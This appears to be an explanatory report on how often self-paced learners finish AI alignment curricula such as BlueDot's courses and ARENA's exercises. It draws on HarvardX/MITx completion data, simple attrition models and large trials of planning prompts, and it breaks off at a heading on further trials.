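# Completion, dropout and learning-science evidence for self-paced study of AI alignment

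## Studying alignment alone, and what it means to finish

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the material for learning it is free online, including reading lists and notebooks of coding exercises with solutions. Some people work through it in a cohort, a group that takes the same course on the same timetable. Others do self-paced study, setting their own timetable with no required sessions or outside deadlines. A solo learner has no group, teacher or programme.

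Nobody appears to have published a count of how many solo learners finish an alignment curriculum. Any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are open to anyone and usually free; experiments with planning prompts and deadlines; records of group-taught alignment programmes; and research on how people learn from examples, tests and practice. These studies define "finishing" differently, and some measure learning but not completion.

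### Readings with discussion

BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit, has run free online courses on AI safety since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video call with about eight peers and an expert who leads the discussion. The course assumes a basic understanding of how developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

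Twelve of the 30 hours are calls, which a solo learner misses. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* gives a time for each part of units two to six. These add up to about 14 hours for someone who studies the safety testing of one of the four AI companies on offer. With two or three hours for the first unit, the solo version takes 16 or 17 hours.

For example, the outline allows 70 minutes for one part of the second unit, "Teaching AI right from wrong". According to BlueDot Impact's *Training safer models*, 35 of those minutes are for three short readings about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. One reading recounts how the early language model GPT-2 came to produce lewd text, another explains RLHF, and the third describes its problems as a safety measure. Exercises presumably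 fill the other 35 minutes, and there are two optional texts.

Almost all of this is open to people outside the course. In a guide for groups running their own version, BlueDot Impact (2026) lets anyone share and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents. A solo learner can therefore read what the cohort reads and check written answers against a model answer, but has nobody to challenge a misreading and no weekly meeting to set a deadline for the reading. An earlier self-paced course, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*, involved about 16 hours of reading plus exercises. BlueDot also divided that material into weeks, but only as a suggested pace.

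### Coding exercises

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp in London. Its participants need to code well in Python and to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They spend an optional first week on neural networks, then a week each on:

- transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model;
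- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards;
- evaluations, which test what a model can and will do;
- a project of their own.

Most days consist of structured exercises that participants solve in pairs, with teaching assistants at hand. ARENA puts the same exercises online for everyone.

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how its author builds an exercise set. The author first reproduces the main results of a published paper in a notebook, then turns chosen pieces of the code into exercises, each of which should test a single idea. Path patching, for example, traces which parts of a model influence its output. It has many variants, some complicated, so the first exercise covers only the simplest. Every section opens with a few learning objectives, and hints mark the places where the author got stuck. A section should ideally end in a plot or some model output,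 because passing a test is not very satisfying on its own.

ARENA contains a great deal of material. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists five chapters with a total of 33 exercise sets, twelve of them in the interpretability chapter. Several of the newest sets take one to two days each, according to the announcement *New ARENA material*. According to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, the interpretability week has nine days of content, and even the participants in London attempt only part of it.

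ARENA asked the 26 people who completed its programme in June 2026 how long they would have needed to reach the same level unsupervised. Their average answers were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, a total of 9.6 weeks excluding the final project. If those are 40-hour weeks, that is 384 hours, which would take 48 weeks for someone studying eight hours a week alongside a job.

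That figure is a guess by participants who had not tried studying the material alone, and it varies between intakes. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4 from one intake to the next, although ARENA had added material to that chapter in the meantime. The figure may also be too low for a typical solo learner, since the participants had passed a coding test and an interview to get in. In London, a pair who are both stuck can call a teaching assistant. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* advises solo learners to expect to struggle more often and for longer without one. ARENA prescribes no pace or method for people outside the programme, but it offers a Slack workspace where they can look for a study group.

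### Finishing, learning and being able to do research

The blog post *ARENA learning experience* records one solo learner spending 42.7 hours on an earlier edition of the curriculum, about a ninth of the 384. The learner worked on parts of all four chapters of that edition but skipped ray tracing, three parts of the exercise on backpropagation (the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights), some of the interpretability exercises and most of the chapter on training at scale. This person finished if finishing means reaching the last chapter, but clearly didn't if it means doing the exercises.

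Kaieda is an even harder case. By August 2026, Kaieda had worked on optimisation, the two introductory sets on transformers and interpretability, and part of a later set, but had not opened the last three chapters. Kaieda advises beginners to aim for the two introductory sets and then follow their interests. The *New ARENA material* announcement similarly says that more people should use LLMs to get through the exercises faster and complete only those that seem worthwhile. A learner who takes this advice will never complete 33 sets, but has not failed. Measuring a completion rate for such a curriculum therefore requires deciding beforehand which parts count.

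It also needs a cut-off date, because without one a pause in self-paced study looks the same as dropping out. One reader commented under the same announcement that they had started ARENA a while ago, stalled, taken a long break, and now felt like continuing. In a course with an end date, they would have been recorded as a dropout.

Learning the material is a separate outcome from finishing it. The learner who logged 42.7 hours skipped large parts but still came away with a new view of how to understand language models. Someone else could paste in every solution, reach the end and remember little. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account, reports gaining "at least a working map" of unfamiliar areas of the field. That is a reasonable result for 30 hours, but it is self-reported. Measuring what people have learned requires a test, preferably some weeks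 later and on problems that differ from the ones they practised. ARENA measures learning through self-ratings and counts its participants' job prospects separately.

Many of these learners ultimately want to be able to do research, and *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the exercises do not train this ability. The exercises are small and self-contained, each with a right answer and a ready-made test to confirm it, whereas a researcher has to design the experiment, set up the infrastructure and decide what is worth trying, without knowing whether any of it will work. The newer exercises partly address this. In one, students have to work out why an attempt to steer a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity failed. This is closer to research, but whoever wrote the exercise chose the failure in advance and knew it had an explanation.

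Both organisations seem to treat moving from coursework to a project as a distinct step. ARENA reserves its last week for a project, usually replicating a paper. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* is a separate programme in which participants spend 25 hours on their own work, with weekly check-ins from an expert. A solo learner who has completed every reading and exercise still has not done a project of this kind.

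### The starting group

A completion rate is the number of finishers divided by the number of people in a starting group, and it can be several times higher or lower depending on which group is chosen. In a hypothetical course, 1,000 people register, 450 of them open the first page, 200 of those intend to finish, and 40 of the 200 do.

| Starting group | People | Finishers | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
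| Registered | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Opened the course | 450 | 40 | 8.9% |
| Intended to finish | 200 | 40 | 20% |

All of these rates are correct. The 4% is useful to an organiser who wants to know how many of a thousand sign-ups finish. Someone who has already decided to study the whole course belongs with the 200, so 20% is the better first guess for them. The 20% is also the hardest rate to measure, because organisers have to ask people what they intend, and those who answer may be keener than the rest.

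There is no register of people who start ARENA on their own. The closest substitutes are the star and fork counts on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. On 12 August 2026, Kaieda found 1,223 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 777 forks (personal copies). Neither is a count of people who started, because people bookmark things they never open, and a learner can do the exercises in a browser without making a copy.

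### Loss over time

Attrition is the loss of learners between the start and the end of a course. The simplest model of it assumes that the same fraction *h* of those still present leaves every week. After one week a fraction 1 − *h* remains. The next week removes the same share of a smaller group, which leaves (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and after *n* weeks the fraction remaining is

(1 − *h*)^*n*

If 5% of the remaining learners leave each week, about 74% of those who started are left after 6 weeks, the length of BlueDot's part-time course. About 9% are left after 48 weeks, which is how long ARENA might take someone studying eight hours a week. The learners and the quality of the material are the same in both cases, so fewer people finish the longer curriculum only because they have more weeks in which to leave.

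If *h* stays at 5%, the same arithmetic favours studying faster. At 20 hours a week, ARENA's 384 hours take a little over 19 weeks, and 37% would remain at the end. But a person who tries to fit 20 hours of study around a job may well be more likely to give up in any given week.

Real attrition is heaviest early, so the formula is only a first approximation. People with a passing interest drop out in the first weeks, and those who remain are more committed. The formula's error grows with the length of the course. Suppose 20% leave in the first week and 2% in each week after that. After 6 weeks 72% remain, close to the 74% above. After 48 weeks 31% remain, more than three times what the constant rate gives. Retention at six weeks is therefore a poor guide to retention over a year of solo study.

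### Effect sizes, trials and correlations

Studies of learning usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If learners who used one study method average 70 marks on a test, learners who used another average 65, and the standard deviation is 10 marks, the effect size is (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average learner in the better group does better than about 69% of the other group. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five marks would be an effect size of only 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales.

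An effect size for test scores doesn't show how many people finished the course, and dropout can distort it because only those who stay take the final test. If a course drives away the weakest third of its students, the average score among the rest will be higher, even if the course taught nobody any better.

How learners came to be in one group or the other matters just as much. For example, 100 solo learners might include 50 determined ones, who finish 40% of the time, and 50 casual ones, who finish 10% of the time. Joining an online study group changes neither rate. If 40 determined and 10 casual learners join one, 17 of the 50 joiners finish (16 determined and 1 casual), or 34%. Of the 50 who don't join, 8 finish, or 16%. Joiners finish about twice as often, even though the study group has no effect. Any correlation among people who chose their own behaviour could arise this way. Researchers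 can adjust for differences they have measured, such as education or earlier grades, but determination is hard to measure.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who is offered a study group. This splits determined and casual learners roughly evenly between the two halves, along with people who have free evenings, fast computers or other unrecorded advantages. If one half finishes more often, by a margin too large to be luck, the offer of a study group is the likely cause. The comparison has to include everyone in each half, even those who ignored the offer, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. No such trial seems to exist for alignment courses. ARENA chooses its London participants by coding test and interview, so a gap in completion rates between them and people working alone at home would reflect the selection as well as the teaching.

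## Completion in the Harvard and MIT open online courses

Nobody counts the people who study AI alignment alone, but Harvard and MIT have counted the learners in their free online courses since 2012, when they founded the MOOC platform edX. Learners there watch recorded lectures, read, and answer problems that a computer usually marks. They mostly work on their own but can use a discussion forum. edX logs every click, and the two universities let researchers use the logs from their courses, called HarvardX and MITx.

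### Six years of courses

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every HarvardX and MITx course on edX up to May 2018. The data covered 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. On average, 52% of those who registered for a course never opened it.

In these data, finishing a course means reaching the passing grade. The table gives the percentage of learners who finished in three overlapping groups: everyone who opened a course, those who said in a survey that they intended to finish it, and those who paid for a certificate that verified their identity.

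| Year (June to May) | Opened the course | Intended to finish | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

The article has no yearly completion rate for everyone who registered. About half of them never opened the course, so the rate must be roughly half the figures in the first column, or between 1.5% and 3%.

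Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that completion "has not budged in six years", despite the money and research that went into the courses. But among people who opened a course, completion fell by almost half after 2014–15. Some of the last year's drop may be an artefact, because people who joined in spring 2018 were still partway through when the data ended. The other two columns show no clear trend.

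The middle column is the closest match for a solo learner who has decided to work through a whole curriculum. Over the five years, 107,425 of the 695,941 people who said they would finish a course did so (15%).

Most people did not register for another course the following year. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% did, and the rates for the next three cohorts were 27%, 23% and 12%. For people who started in 2016–17, the article's text gives 7%, but its table lists 53,030 returners out of 531,213, which is 10%. A low return rate is weak evidence of failure, since someone who wanted only one statistics course has no reason to take a second. It is more worrying for a subject that takes several courses to learn.

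### What learners intended

Reich looked at intention more closely in *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent* (2014). He studied nine HarvardX courses from 2013–14, which had 290,606 registrants. He used a survey that asked people at the start whether they planned to earn a certificate, do some of the activities without earning one, or only browse, or whether they were undecided. He then checked the logs to see who earned a certificate.

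| Stated plan | Share of respondents | Earned a certificate (average of nine courses) | Earned a certificate (all learners pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a certificate | 56% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Do some activities | 26% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Undecided | 15% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Browse | 3% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

The two right-hand columns differ because an average of courses gives each course the same weight, while pooling gives each learner the same weight. The largest course, on science and cooking, had 27,610 respondents, and under 10% of those who intended to finish did so.

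Intention predicted completion better than age, education or any other personal characteristic Reich could measure. With those characteristics and differences between courses held constant, people who planned to earn a certificate were 4.5 times as likely to earn one as people who planned to browse. Still, about four in five of the people who planned to earn a certificate did not. Even in the course where they did best, on health and society, only 36% earned one.

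Reich's pooled percentages also imply that about 10,600 respondents earned certificates and that about 1,900 of them (18%) had not planned to.

*HarvardX and MITx* (Ho, Chuang and colleagues, 2015) covered two years and 68 courses, and found that 24% of respondents who intended to earn a certificate did so, compared with 8% of other respondents. The 24% figure is higher than the 11.5% that a later article, *The MOOC Pivot*, reports for 2013–14, even though the courses overlap. The later article does not explain the difference. A range of 15% to 24% is about as precise as this evidence allows.

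Reich's 22% is probably too high for someone working through an alignment curriculum, for two reasons. Only 27% of registrants answered the survey, and they were keener than the rest, with 16.5% earning a certificate against 5.9% of all registrants. The courses also closed between 53 and 158 days after launch, and work submitted later did not count, whereas a learner at home with the ARENA notebooks has no deadline. On the other hand, saying in a survey that you intend to finish takes no effort, and a person who has already set aside two evenings a week for alignment may be more serious than the average respondent who said so.

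### Technical courses

Completion was lower in the subjects nearest to alignment. In the two-year data, Ho and colleagues found average certification rates of 7% in computer science and 6% in other science, technology and mathematics courses, compared with 14% in the humanities, which included design and education. These are percentages of everyone who opened a course, whether or not they intended to finish it. One of the nine courses Reich studied was on data analysis in genomics, and 14.6% of the people who intended to finish it did so, below the average of 22.1%.

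In *Going over the cliff*, Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020) followed 20,134 people who had filled in the opening survey for CS50x, Harvard's introduction to programming and one of the largest courses on edX. Two-thirds described themselves as somewhat or strongly motivated to finish. Only 996 of the 20,134 (about 5%) completed all eight problem sets. In an astronomy course the same researchers studied, 3,051 of 12,913 learners (about 24%) completed all sixteen, although a smaller share of its learners had been motivated to finish.

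Programming assignments do not necessarily discourage committed learners. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the MOOC company Coursera, and three colleagues compared 40 Coursera classes in *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013). Among committed learners, classes with programming assignments kept more of their lecture audience from hour to hour than other classes. But this measures lecture watching, and someone can watch every lecture without submitting any code, so the CS50x problem sets are the better comparison for ARENA.

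### When people leave

In the first year of HarvardX and MITx, about half of a course's registrants stopped in the first week, and 16% of those remaining stopped in the second (Ho, Reich and colleagues, 2014, *HarvardX and MITx*).

He divided each course into slices of 2% of its length, or about two days in a course of average length, and calculated the fraction of still-active people who stopped in each slice. Among people who intended to finish, about 9% stopped in the first slice. The rate soon fell, stayed under 5% per slice between 15% and 50% of the way through the course, and rose again in the second half. Some of the late rise comes from how he defined stopping. He counted anyone without a certificate as having stopped on their last active day, so a person who worked to the end and narrowly failed also appears as a late dropout.

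Reich advises course teams to concentrate on the opening days, when the dropout rate is highest, but those days account for only a small part of the total loss among people who intend to finish. About 9% of them leave in the first interval, and half have left by the time 35% of the course has passed. A solo learner who gets through the first week of an alignment curriculum still faces most of the risk of dropping out.

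Koller and her colleagues proposed refining the constant-rate formula, (1 − *h*)^*n*, by dividing learners into committed and uncommitted groups, each with its own constant *h*. This model fitted lecture watching well. In the median class, 92% of the committed group stayed for each further hour of video. At eight or nine hours of video a month, only about half of that group would remain after a month.

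When Reich sorted people by their stated intentions instead, he found that every group's dropout rate fell after the start and rose later. Browsers were more likely to leave at any point than people who intended to finish, and the ratio between the groups' rates stayed roughly constant throughout the course.

### Why paying learners finish more often

About half of the learners who paid for a certificate finished, compared with 3% to 6% of everyone who opened a course. In the two-year report, across 12 courses with fees of $25 to $250, Ho, Chuang and colleagues found 59% among payers and 5% among the rest. There are at least three possible reasons:

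- People who already expect to finish are the ones who buy a certificate (selection).
- Wanting the certificate keeps them working.
- Having spent the money makes them reluctant to waste it, which economists call a sunk-cost effect.

Selection seems to account for most of the gap in completion between students who pay for a certificate and those who don't. In the first Coursera class to sell verified certificates, on nutrition, 74% of payers and 9% of non-payers finished. Among students who expressed a strong intention to finish in the instructors' survey a month into the class, 96% of payers and 84% of non-payers did, which narrows the gap from 65 points to 12. Both rates are so high because everyone in that comparison had already lasted a month. Koller's article in EDUCAUSE Review treats the remaining 12 points as a possible effect of the money, but the payers may have been more determined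 in ways that the survey didn't measure.

Goli, Chintagunta and Sriram (2021) tried to separate the other two effects with data from over 70 Coursera courses. They followed individuals from milestone to milestone, which let them adjust for the fact that payers are more inclined to stay engaged in the first place. The prospect of a certificate raised engagement by 8% to 9% until the learner had a high enough grade to get one. Having paid raised it by 17% to 20%, but only for a few weeks. These estimates depend on the adjustment and have changed since 2019, when the University of Michigan's *Research shows certificates boost MOOC completion rates*, an account of the same research, reported a 10% to 12% rise in engagement.

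The effects on engagement may not carry over to completion, but if both raised completion in the same proportion, a rate of 5% would become 5% × 1.09 × 1.20, or about 6.5%. Small gains at each milestone could add up to more than that over a whole course, but they are very unlikely to raise completion to 59%.

Free certificates are another way to test the effect of money. Littenberg-Tobias, Ruiperez Valiente and Reich (2020) examined two cases in *Studying Learner Behavior in Online Courses With Free-Certificate Coupons*. In the first, a donor covered the $49 fee for everyone in two courses for teachers, and 13% of learners signed up for a certificate, compared with 3% in similar courses that charged. Those who signed up for free finished slightly more often than those who paid (47% against 41%), though they should have finished less often if the payment itself kept people going.

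The second case had the opposite result. A programme on quantum computing cost $3,900, but IBM's staff could take it free. The staff finished 50% of the courses they signed up for, while paying learners finished 77%. Part of the difference comes from IBM staff who never opened the course. Among people who did, the rates were 68% for staff and 85% for paying learners.

Payment was not randomly assigned in either case. The free and paid certificates for teachers belonged to different courses, and the IBM staff were older and far more likely to have doctorates. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which a Dutch university offered students an extra tutorial at full price, at a small or large discount, or free. The researchers found no significant relationship between the price and either attendance or grades.

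Signing up for a certificate may therefore matter more than paying for it. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues suggest that signing up sets a goal people dislike missing, whatever they paid. This fits the results from the teachers' courses, though the data cannot rule out that the people who signed up were more motivated to begin with.

Someone studying the ARENA notebooks alone pays nothing and gets no certificate, so the 50% completion rate for paying learners is the wrong forecast. Charging a typical learner $50 would not raise their chance of finishing from 15% to 50%. If a solo learner stakes money, Goli and colleagues' result suggests that the effect of a single payment at the start would wear off within weeks, long before the end of a 48-week curriculum.

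### The case against completion rates

Koller and her colleagues argued that the completion rate is a poor measure of whether a free course has succeeded. They compared enrolling to borrowing a library book, which nobody considers a failure because some borrowers read only a few chapters. On Coursera, about twice as many people watched at least 90% of the lectures as earned a certificate. Joining is free, so people sign up to look around or to bookmark a course for later. Koller had an interest in defending Coursera, but the argument doesn't depend on her being impartial.

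In their first-year report, Ho and colleagues went further and called certification rates "misleading and counterproductive". They cite what happened after the president of edX appeared on *The Colbert Report*, an American comedy show, in July 2013. Daily registrations for HarvardX courses rose from 406 to 1,356. In the five days after the broadcast, an average of 24 people a day registered who would go on to earn certificates, twice as many as before. But the certification rate fell from 3.2% to 2.5%, because the number of casual registrants had grown even faster.

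They also warned that an organiser under pressure to raise the completion rate could restrict registration or lower the passing grade. And an expert can earn a certificate without learning anything.

That first year had 841,687 registrations. They divide as follows:

| What the registrant did | Registrations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earned a certificate | 43,196 | 5% |
| Opened at least half of the course, no certificate | 35,937 | 4% |
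| Opened less than half | 469,702 | 56% |
| Never opened it | 292,852 | 35% |

Isaac Chuang, one of the report's co-authors, told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that nearly two-thirds of these people got something out of the courses. His figure counts everyone who opened a course, including people who closed the page a minute later. The 35,937 people in the second row are a better example of people who may have benefited without finishing, but even for them the logs only record which chapters they opened.

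Reich's survey allows a fairer test because it shows what people wanted. About 33,000 respondents did not plan to earn a certificate and did not earn one. Some of them wanted to browse or do a few activities, and the library comparison suits them well. About 35,700 others planned to earn a certificate but did not, so about half of the respondents who left without a certificate had wanted one. The proportion was probably lower among all registrants, since people who skip the survey tend to be less committed.

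The objection therefore applies to the 5% figure but much less to the 22%. People's intentions can change during a course. Some of the 35,700 will have found after three units that they had learned what they came for, while others will have run out of time or found the material too hard. Nobody knows the proportions. HarvardX tried to survey people at the end of its courses, but few answered, and those who did had mostly stayed to the end and were very satisfied.

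In an interview with The Hechinger Report, Ho suggested a different criterion: whether students "complete more of the course than they thought they would" or learn more than they expected. A solo learner could apply this to an alignment curriculum by writing down at the start which parts they want to study and what they hope to be able to do afterwards.

### Dropout at chapter endings

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people are especially likely to leave a course between chapters, as television audiences do between seasons. Their astronomy course had four chapters, which covered planets around other stars, the chemistry of life, the biology of life, and the search for life. CS50x had three chapters. The first mostly used the programming language C, the second used Python and the database language SQL, and the third used JavaScript. Each chapter consisted of units that ended with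 a problem set, though the last chapter of CS50x had only one unit.

The researchers first removed the small share of learners who skipped around. For each unit, they counted how many of the people who had completed the previous unit failed to complete that one. They fitted a smooth curve to these dropout rates, adjusting for age, gender, motivation, prior knowledge and recent activity. If chapter endings made no difference, dropout at the first unit of a new chapter would lie on the curve.

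According to the article's text, the odds of dropping out in both courses were about 1.9 times as high at the start of a new chapter. Odds are the number who leave divided by the number who stay, so if 5 in 100 would normally leave, odds 1.9 times as high mean that about 9 in 100 do. But for the astronomy course, the coefficient in the article's results table implies a ratio of only 1.4. Both figures show higher dropout at the start of a chapter, but the exact size of the effect is less certain than the text suggests.

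A similar increase in the odds of dropping out raised dropout much more in the programming course, CS50x, because more of its learners were already close to quitting. CS50x lost 95% of its learners over eight problem sets, an average of about 31% of the remaining learners per set, compared with 9% in astronomy. The estimated probability of dropping out rose by 2 to 4 percentage points at the astronomy boundaries, and by about 14 and 15 points at the two boundaries in CS50x. The effect grew from one boundary to the next in astronomy. It showed no clear trend in CS50x, though two boundaries are too few to say much about one.

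Chen and colleagues think finishing a chapter gives people a sense of closure, possibly combined with fatigue. They point out that someone who stops there may be satisfied with having learned one topic completely and not need the next. They can't distinguish that person from one who gave up using their data. They also can't separate the effect of the chapter boundary from the effect of the material after it, which in CS50x was a new programming language. Both courses already had some features meant to encourage people to continue to the next chapter, such as previews, so the effect might have been larger without them.

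They advise course designers to play down the division between chapters, end each one with an open question, and explain how the next follows from it. There is some evidence that people look at the start of a new part even if they don't then do the work. According to UBC's *Persistence patterns in massive open online courses (MOOCs)* (2016), a study of more than two million registrants in courses from Vanderbilt University found that overview lectures and the first lecture of each week drew more viewers than other lectures.

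ARENA has this kind of boundary between its chapters on interpretability and reinforcement learning, where both the subject and the techniques change. A solo learner who wants to finish both could do the first reinforcement learning exercise in the same sitting as the last interpretability one, so that they take their break partway through a chapter, though nobody has tested this. A safer use of the finding is to expect people to leave at the boundaries and put the most valuable material before the first one, so that those who stop there have finished a chapter that is useful on its own.

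### How far the old figures apply now

The Harvard and MIT counts stop in 2018, and online courses have changed since. Coursera, Udacity and edX had all begun to put material behind paywalls by then, which changes who enrols. Many courses have also dropped the fixed schedules of the early years. The American Marketing Association's *Can the On-Demand Model Work for Online Educational Platforms Like Coursera* (2024) summarises work by Joy Lu, Eric Bradlow and Wesley Hutchinson, who found that users were more likely to pay but less engaged after courses switched from scheduled to on-demand release. Online alignment material is all on demand, so if anything the older completion rates look optimistic for it.

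Chatbots may have changed programming courses more. A CS50x student who got stuck in 2017 could search the web or wait for a reply on a forum, while a student today can paste the error into an LLM and get a working answer in seconds. This should keep some students from dropping out because they are stuck, but it also makes a completed problem set weaker evidence of learning than it was in 2018.

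## A large trial of planning prompts in online courses

Most people who intend to finish an online course don't, and one simple remedy is to ask them at the start to write down how they will do it. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that specifies when and where someone will act. The chosen time is supposed to trigger the action, so that a learner who planned to study on Tuesday at eight doesn't have to decide again whether to do it. According to the research summarised in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026), a paper about a self-paced learning platform, the decision to do something explains less than a third of the variation in whether people do it, which leaves plenty of room for planning to help.

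Small experiments published in 2017 suggested that a few minutes of writing could raise completion by a quarter or more. Mostly the same researchers then tested the idea with 269,169 students and found no significant gain in overall completion.

### The early experiments

In *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, Yeomans and Reich (2017) asked some students open-ended questions about their plans at the start of three HarvardX courses. The questions raised completion by 29% and payment for certificates by 40%. These are relative increases, so a completion rate of 15% would become a little over 19%. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), the experiment involved 60,000 students, but the 29% applies to those who were committed to the course and fluent in English. Students who were also enrolled in a traditional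 school gained most.

The content of the plans also predicted who would finish. Contrary to what the theory of implementation intentions suggests, students whose plans focused on specific times were unlikely to complete the course. This is only a correlation, and crowded schedules could explain it. Students with little free time have to plan for specific slots, such as "Tuesdays, eight to nine", and they also have a reason to drop out.

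Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs*, tried to raise completion among people in less-developed countries, who made up 39% of those who enrolled in MOOCs between 2012 and 2015 but finished less often than people elsewhere. The researchers suspected that social identity threat was a cause. MIT News describes this threat as a feeling of being unwelcome, or a fear that others will think you less capable because of the group you belong to. Such worries can take up working memory that a learner needs for the course. At the start of the course, the researchers randomly assigned learners to one of three writing activities, two of which were meant to counter the threat. In the value-relevance activity, learners chose values that mattered to them and wrote about how taking the course reflected those values.

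Stanford News (2017) reports samples of 2,286 learners in a Stanford computer science course and 1,165 in a Harvard public policy course. Both kinds of exercise doubled persistence among learners in less-developed countries, and writing about values raised their completion rate from 17% to 41%.

That is a very large effect for one short essay, but the groups were small. Only 16% of the Stanford learners lived in less-developed countries, which is about 366 people, or about 120 per activity if they were split evenly. With two groups of that size, the margin of error on a 24-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from 13 to 35 points.

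### The 2020 trial

*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reported on 247 courses that Harvard, MIT and Stanford offered between September 2016 and May 2019, with students from nearly every country. This larger study took two and a half years, though Reich told EdSurge, an education news site, that he had expected it to take six to nine months.

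Learners first answered survey questions about themselves. The researchers then assigned them at random either to one of five activities or to a control group that went straight on to the course. The activities included:

- long-term planning, in which learners described when and how they would fit the coursework into their lives;
- social accountability, in which they chose someone to hold them to their progress;
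- value relevance, adapted from the 2017 experiments.

Three of the five, including the first two above, were "self-regulation" activities that involved planning ahead.

Before each wave of data came in, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public repository, which stopped them from searching the results afterwards for whichever comparison looked good. They predicted medium to large effects on completion, like those in the earlier experiments. They also made predictions for particular groups, such as that social accountability would help most in countries with less individualistic cultures.

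None of the five activities significantly improved overall completion, but the self-regulation activities made students more active in the first few weeks. Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, reports that the increase from the planning prompt faded after a week or two.

A prompt that reduces dropout only in the first weeks can still raise the completion rate. Suppose 5% of the remaining learners leave every week, and a prompt halves that rate for the first two weeks only. At the end of week two, 5% more people are left than without the prompt. If learners then leave at the usual rate, the course still has 5% more people at the end, however long it is, and a completion rate of 15% becomes nearly 16%. The trial found no such lasting gain, so either the people who stayed because of the prompt left later, or the extra activity came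 from people who would have stayed anyway.

The value-relevance activity did somewhat better, raising completion among students in less-developed countries in both years of the study, but only in courses where those students were finishing much less often than others. In some courses without such a gap, it lowered their completion. The Harvard Gazette reports the gain as "almost 3 percent". Even if that means three percentage points, it is an eighth of the 24 points that the same kind of exercise achieved in 2017.

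### Why the effects shrank

Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that expanding such interventions to many different courses can cut their average effect to about a tenth. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) cites an estimate that programmes lose between 50% and 90% of their effect when introduced on a broad scale, which puts this drop near the top of that range.

Part of the fall may not be real, because small trials that report a clear success tend to overestimate the effect. If a prompt truly raises completion from 15% to 16.5% and a researcher tests it with 1,000 people in each group, the measured difference has to reach about 3.2 percentage points to be statistically significant. The trial can therefore succeed only if chance pushes the measured rate to about 18.2% or higher, which looks like a relative gain of at least 21% when the true gain is 10%. Trials without that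 luck find "no significant effect" and attract less attention. The 2020 trial would have had 45,000 people in each group if it had divided its students evenly. With groups that large, a difference of half a percentage point is enough, so chance matters much less.

A prompt that helps in some courses and does harm in others can have no effect on average, and the value-relevance results show that this happened at least once. Three courses at one university could easily all have been courses where the prompt helps. But this variation doesn't support using the planning prompt for solo study unless someone can identify the courses where it helps, and the trial did not include alignment reading lists.

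Skipped prompts are a weaker explanation. Some people leave the text box blank but still count in the group that got the prompt. If half the group wrote nothing, and were otherwise as likely to finish as the rest, a 29% gain among the writers would still be a gain of about 14% overall. Nine in ten would have had to skip the prompt to bring the overall gain down to 3%. Some people must have left the box blank in the early experiments too. Skipping matters more for what a course can achieve in practice. Only about a quarter of registrants answered the opening survey in Reich's HarvardX courses, so most would have missed even an excellent prompt placed there.

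A fading effect doesn't explain the difference between the trials either. Yeomans and Reich measured completion as well as activity in the first weeks, and their effect lasted to the end of the course.

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, looked at the same problem across 123 randomised trials of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They identified two factors that can explain why results vary so much. One is how motivated people were before the nudge. The 29% came from committed students, and a plan can do little for someone who doesn't much want to finish. The other is substitution, where people do more of the measured behaviour and less of something else that would have served the same end. Some of the early activity in the MOOC trial might be substitution, if students did in week one what they would otherwise have done in week three.

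### Trying to predict who benefits

An activity may help some students and harm others, so in the second year Kizilcec and colleagues tried to give each activity only to the students it would help. They trained machine-learning models on the first year's data and used them to choose activities for new students. According to the Harvard Gazette, this worked no better than assigning activities at random or giving students no activity.

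Targeting by course failed too. The value-relevance activity helps in courses with a gap between richer and poorer countries, so an organiser would need to know before a course starts whether it will have one. The researchers found minimal evidence that their models could predict this gap.

Predicting who will benefit from a prompt is harder than predicting who will finish. Researchers can check a completion forecast against what the student did. But nobody observes the same student both with and without a prompt, so researchers have to infer the benefit from differences between groups of similar students. When the average effect is close to zero, those differences are mostly noise.

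### Other trials
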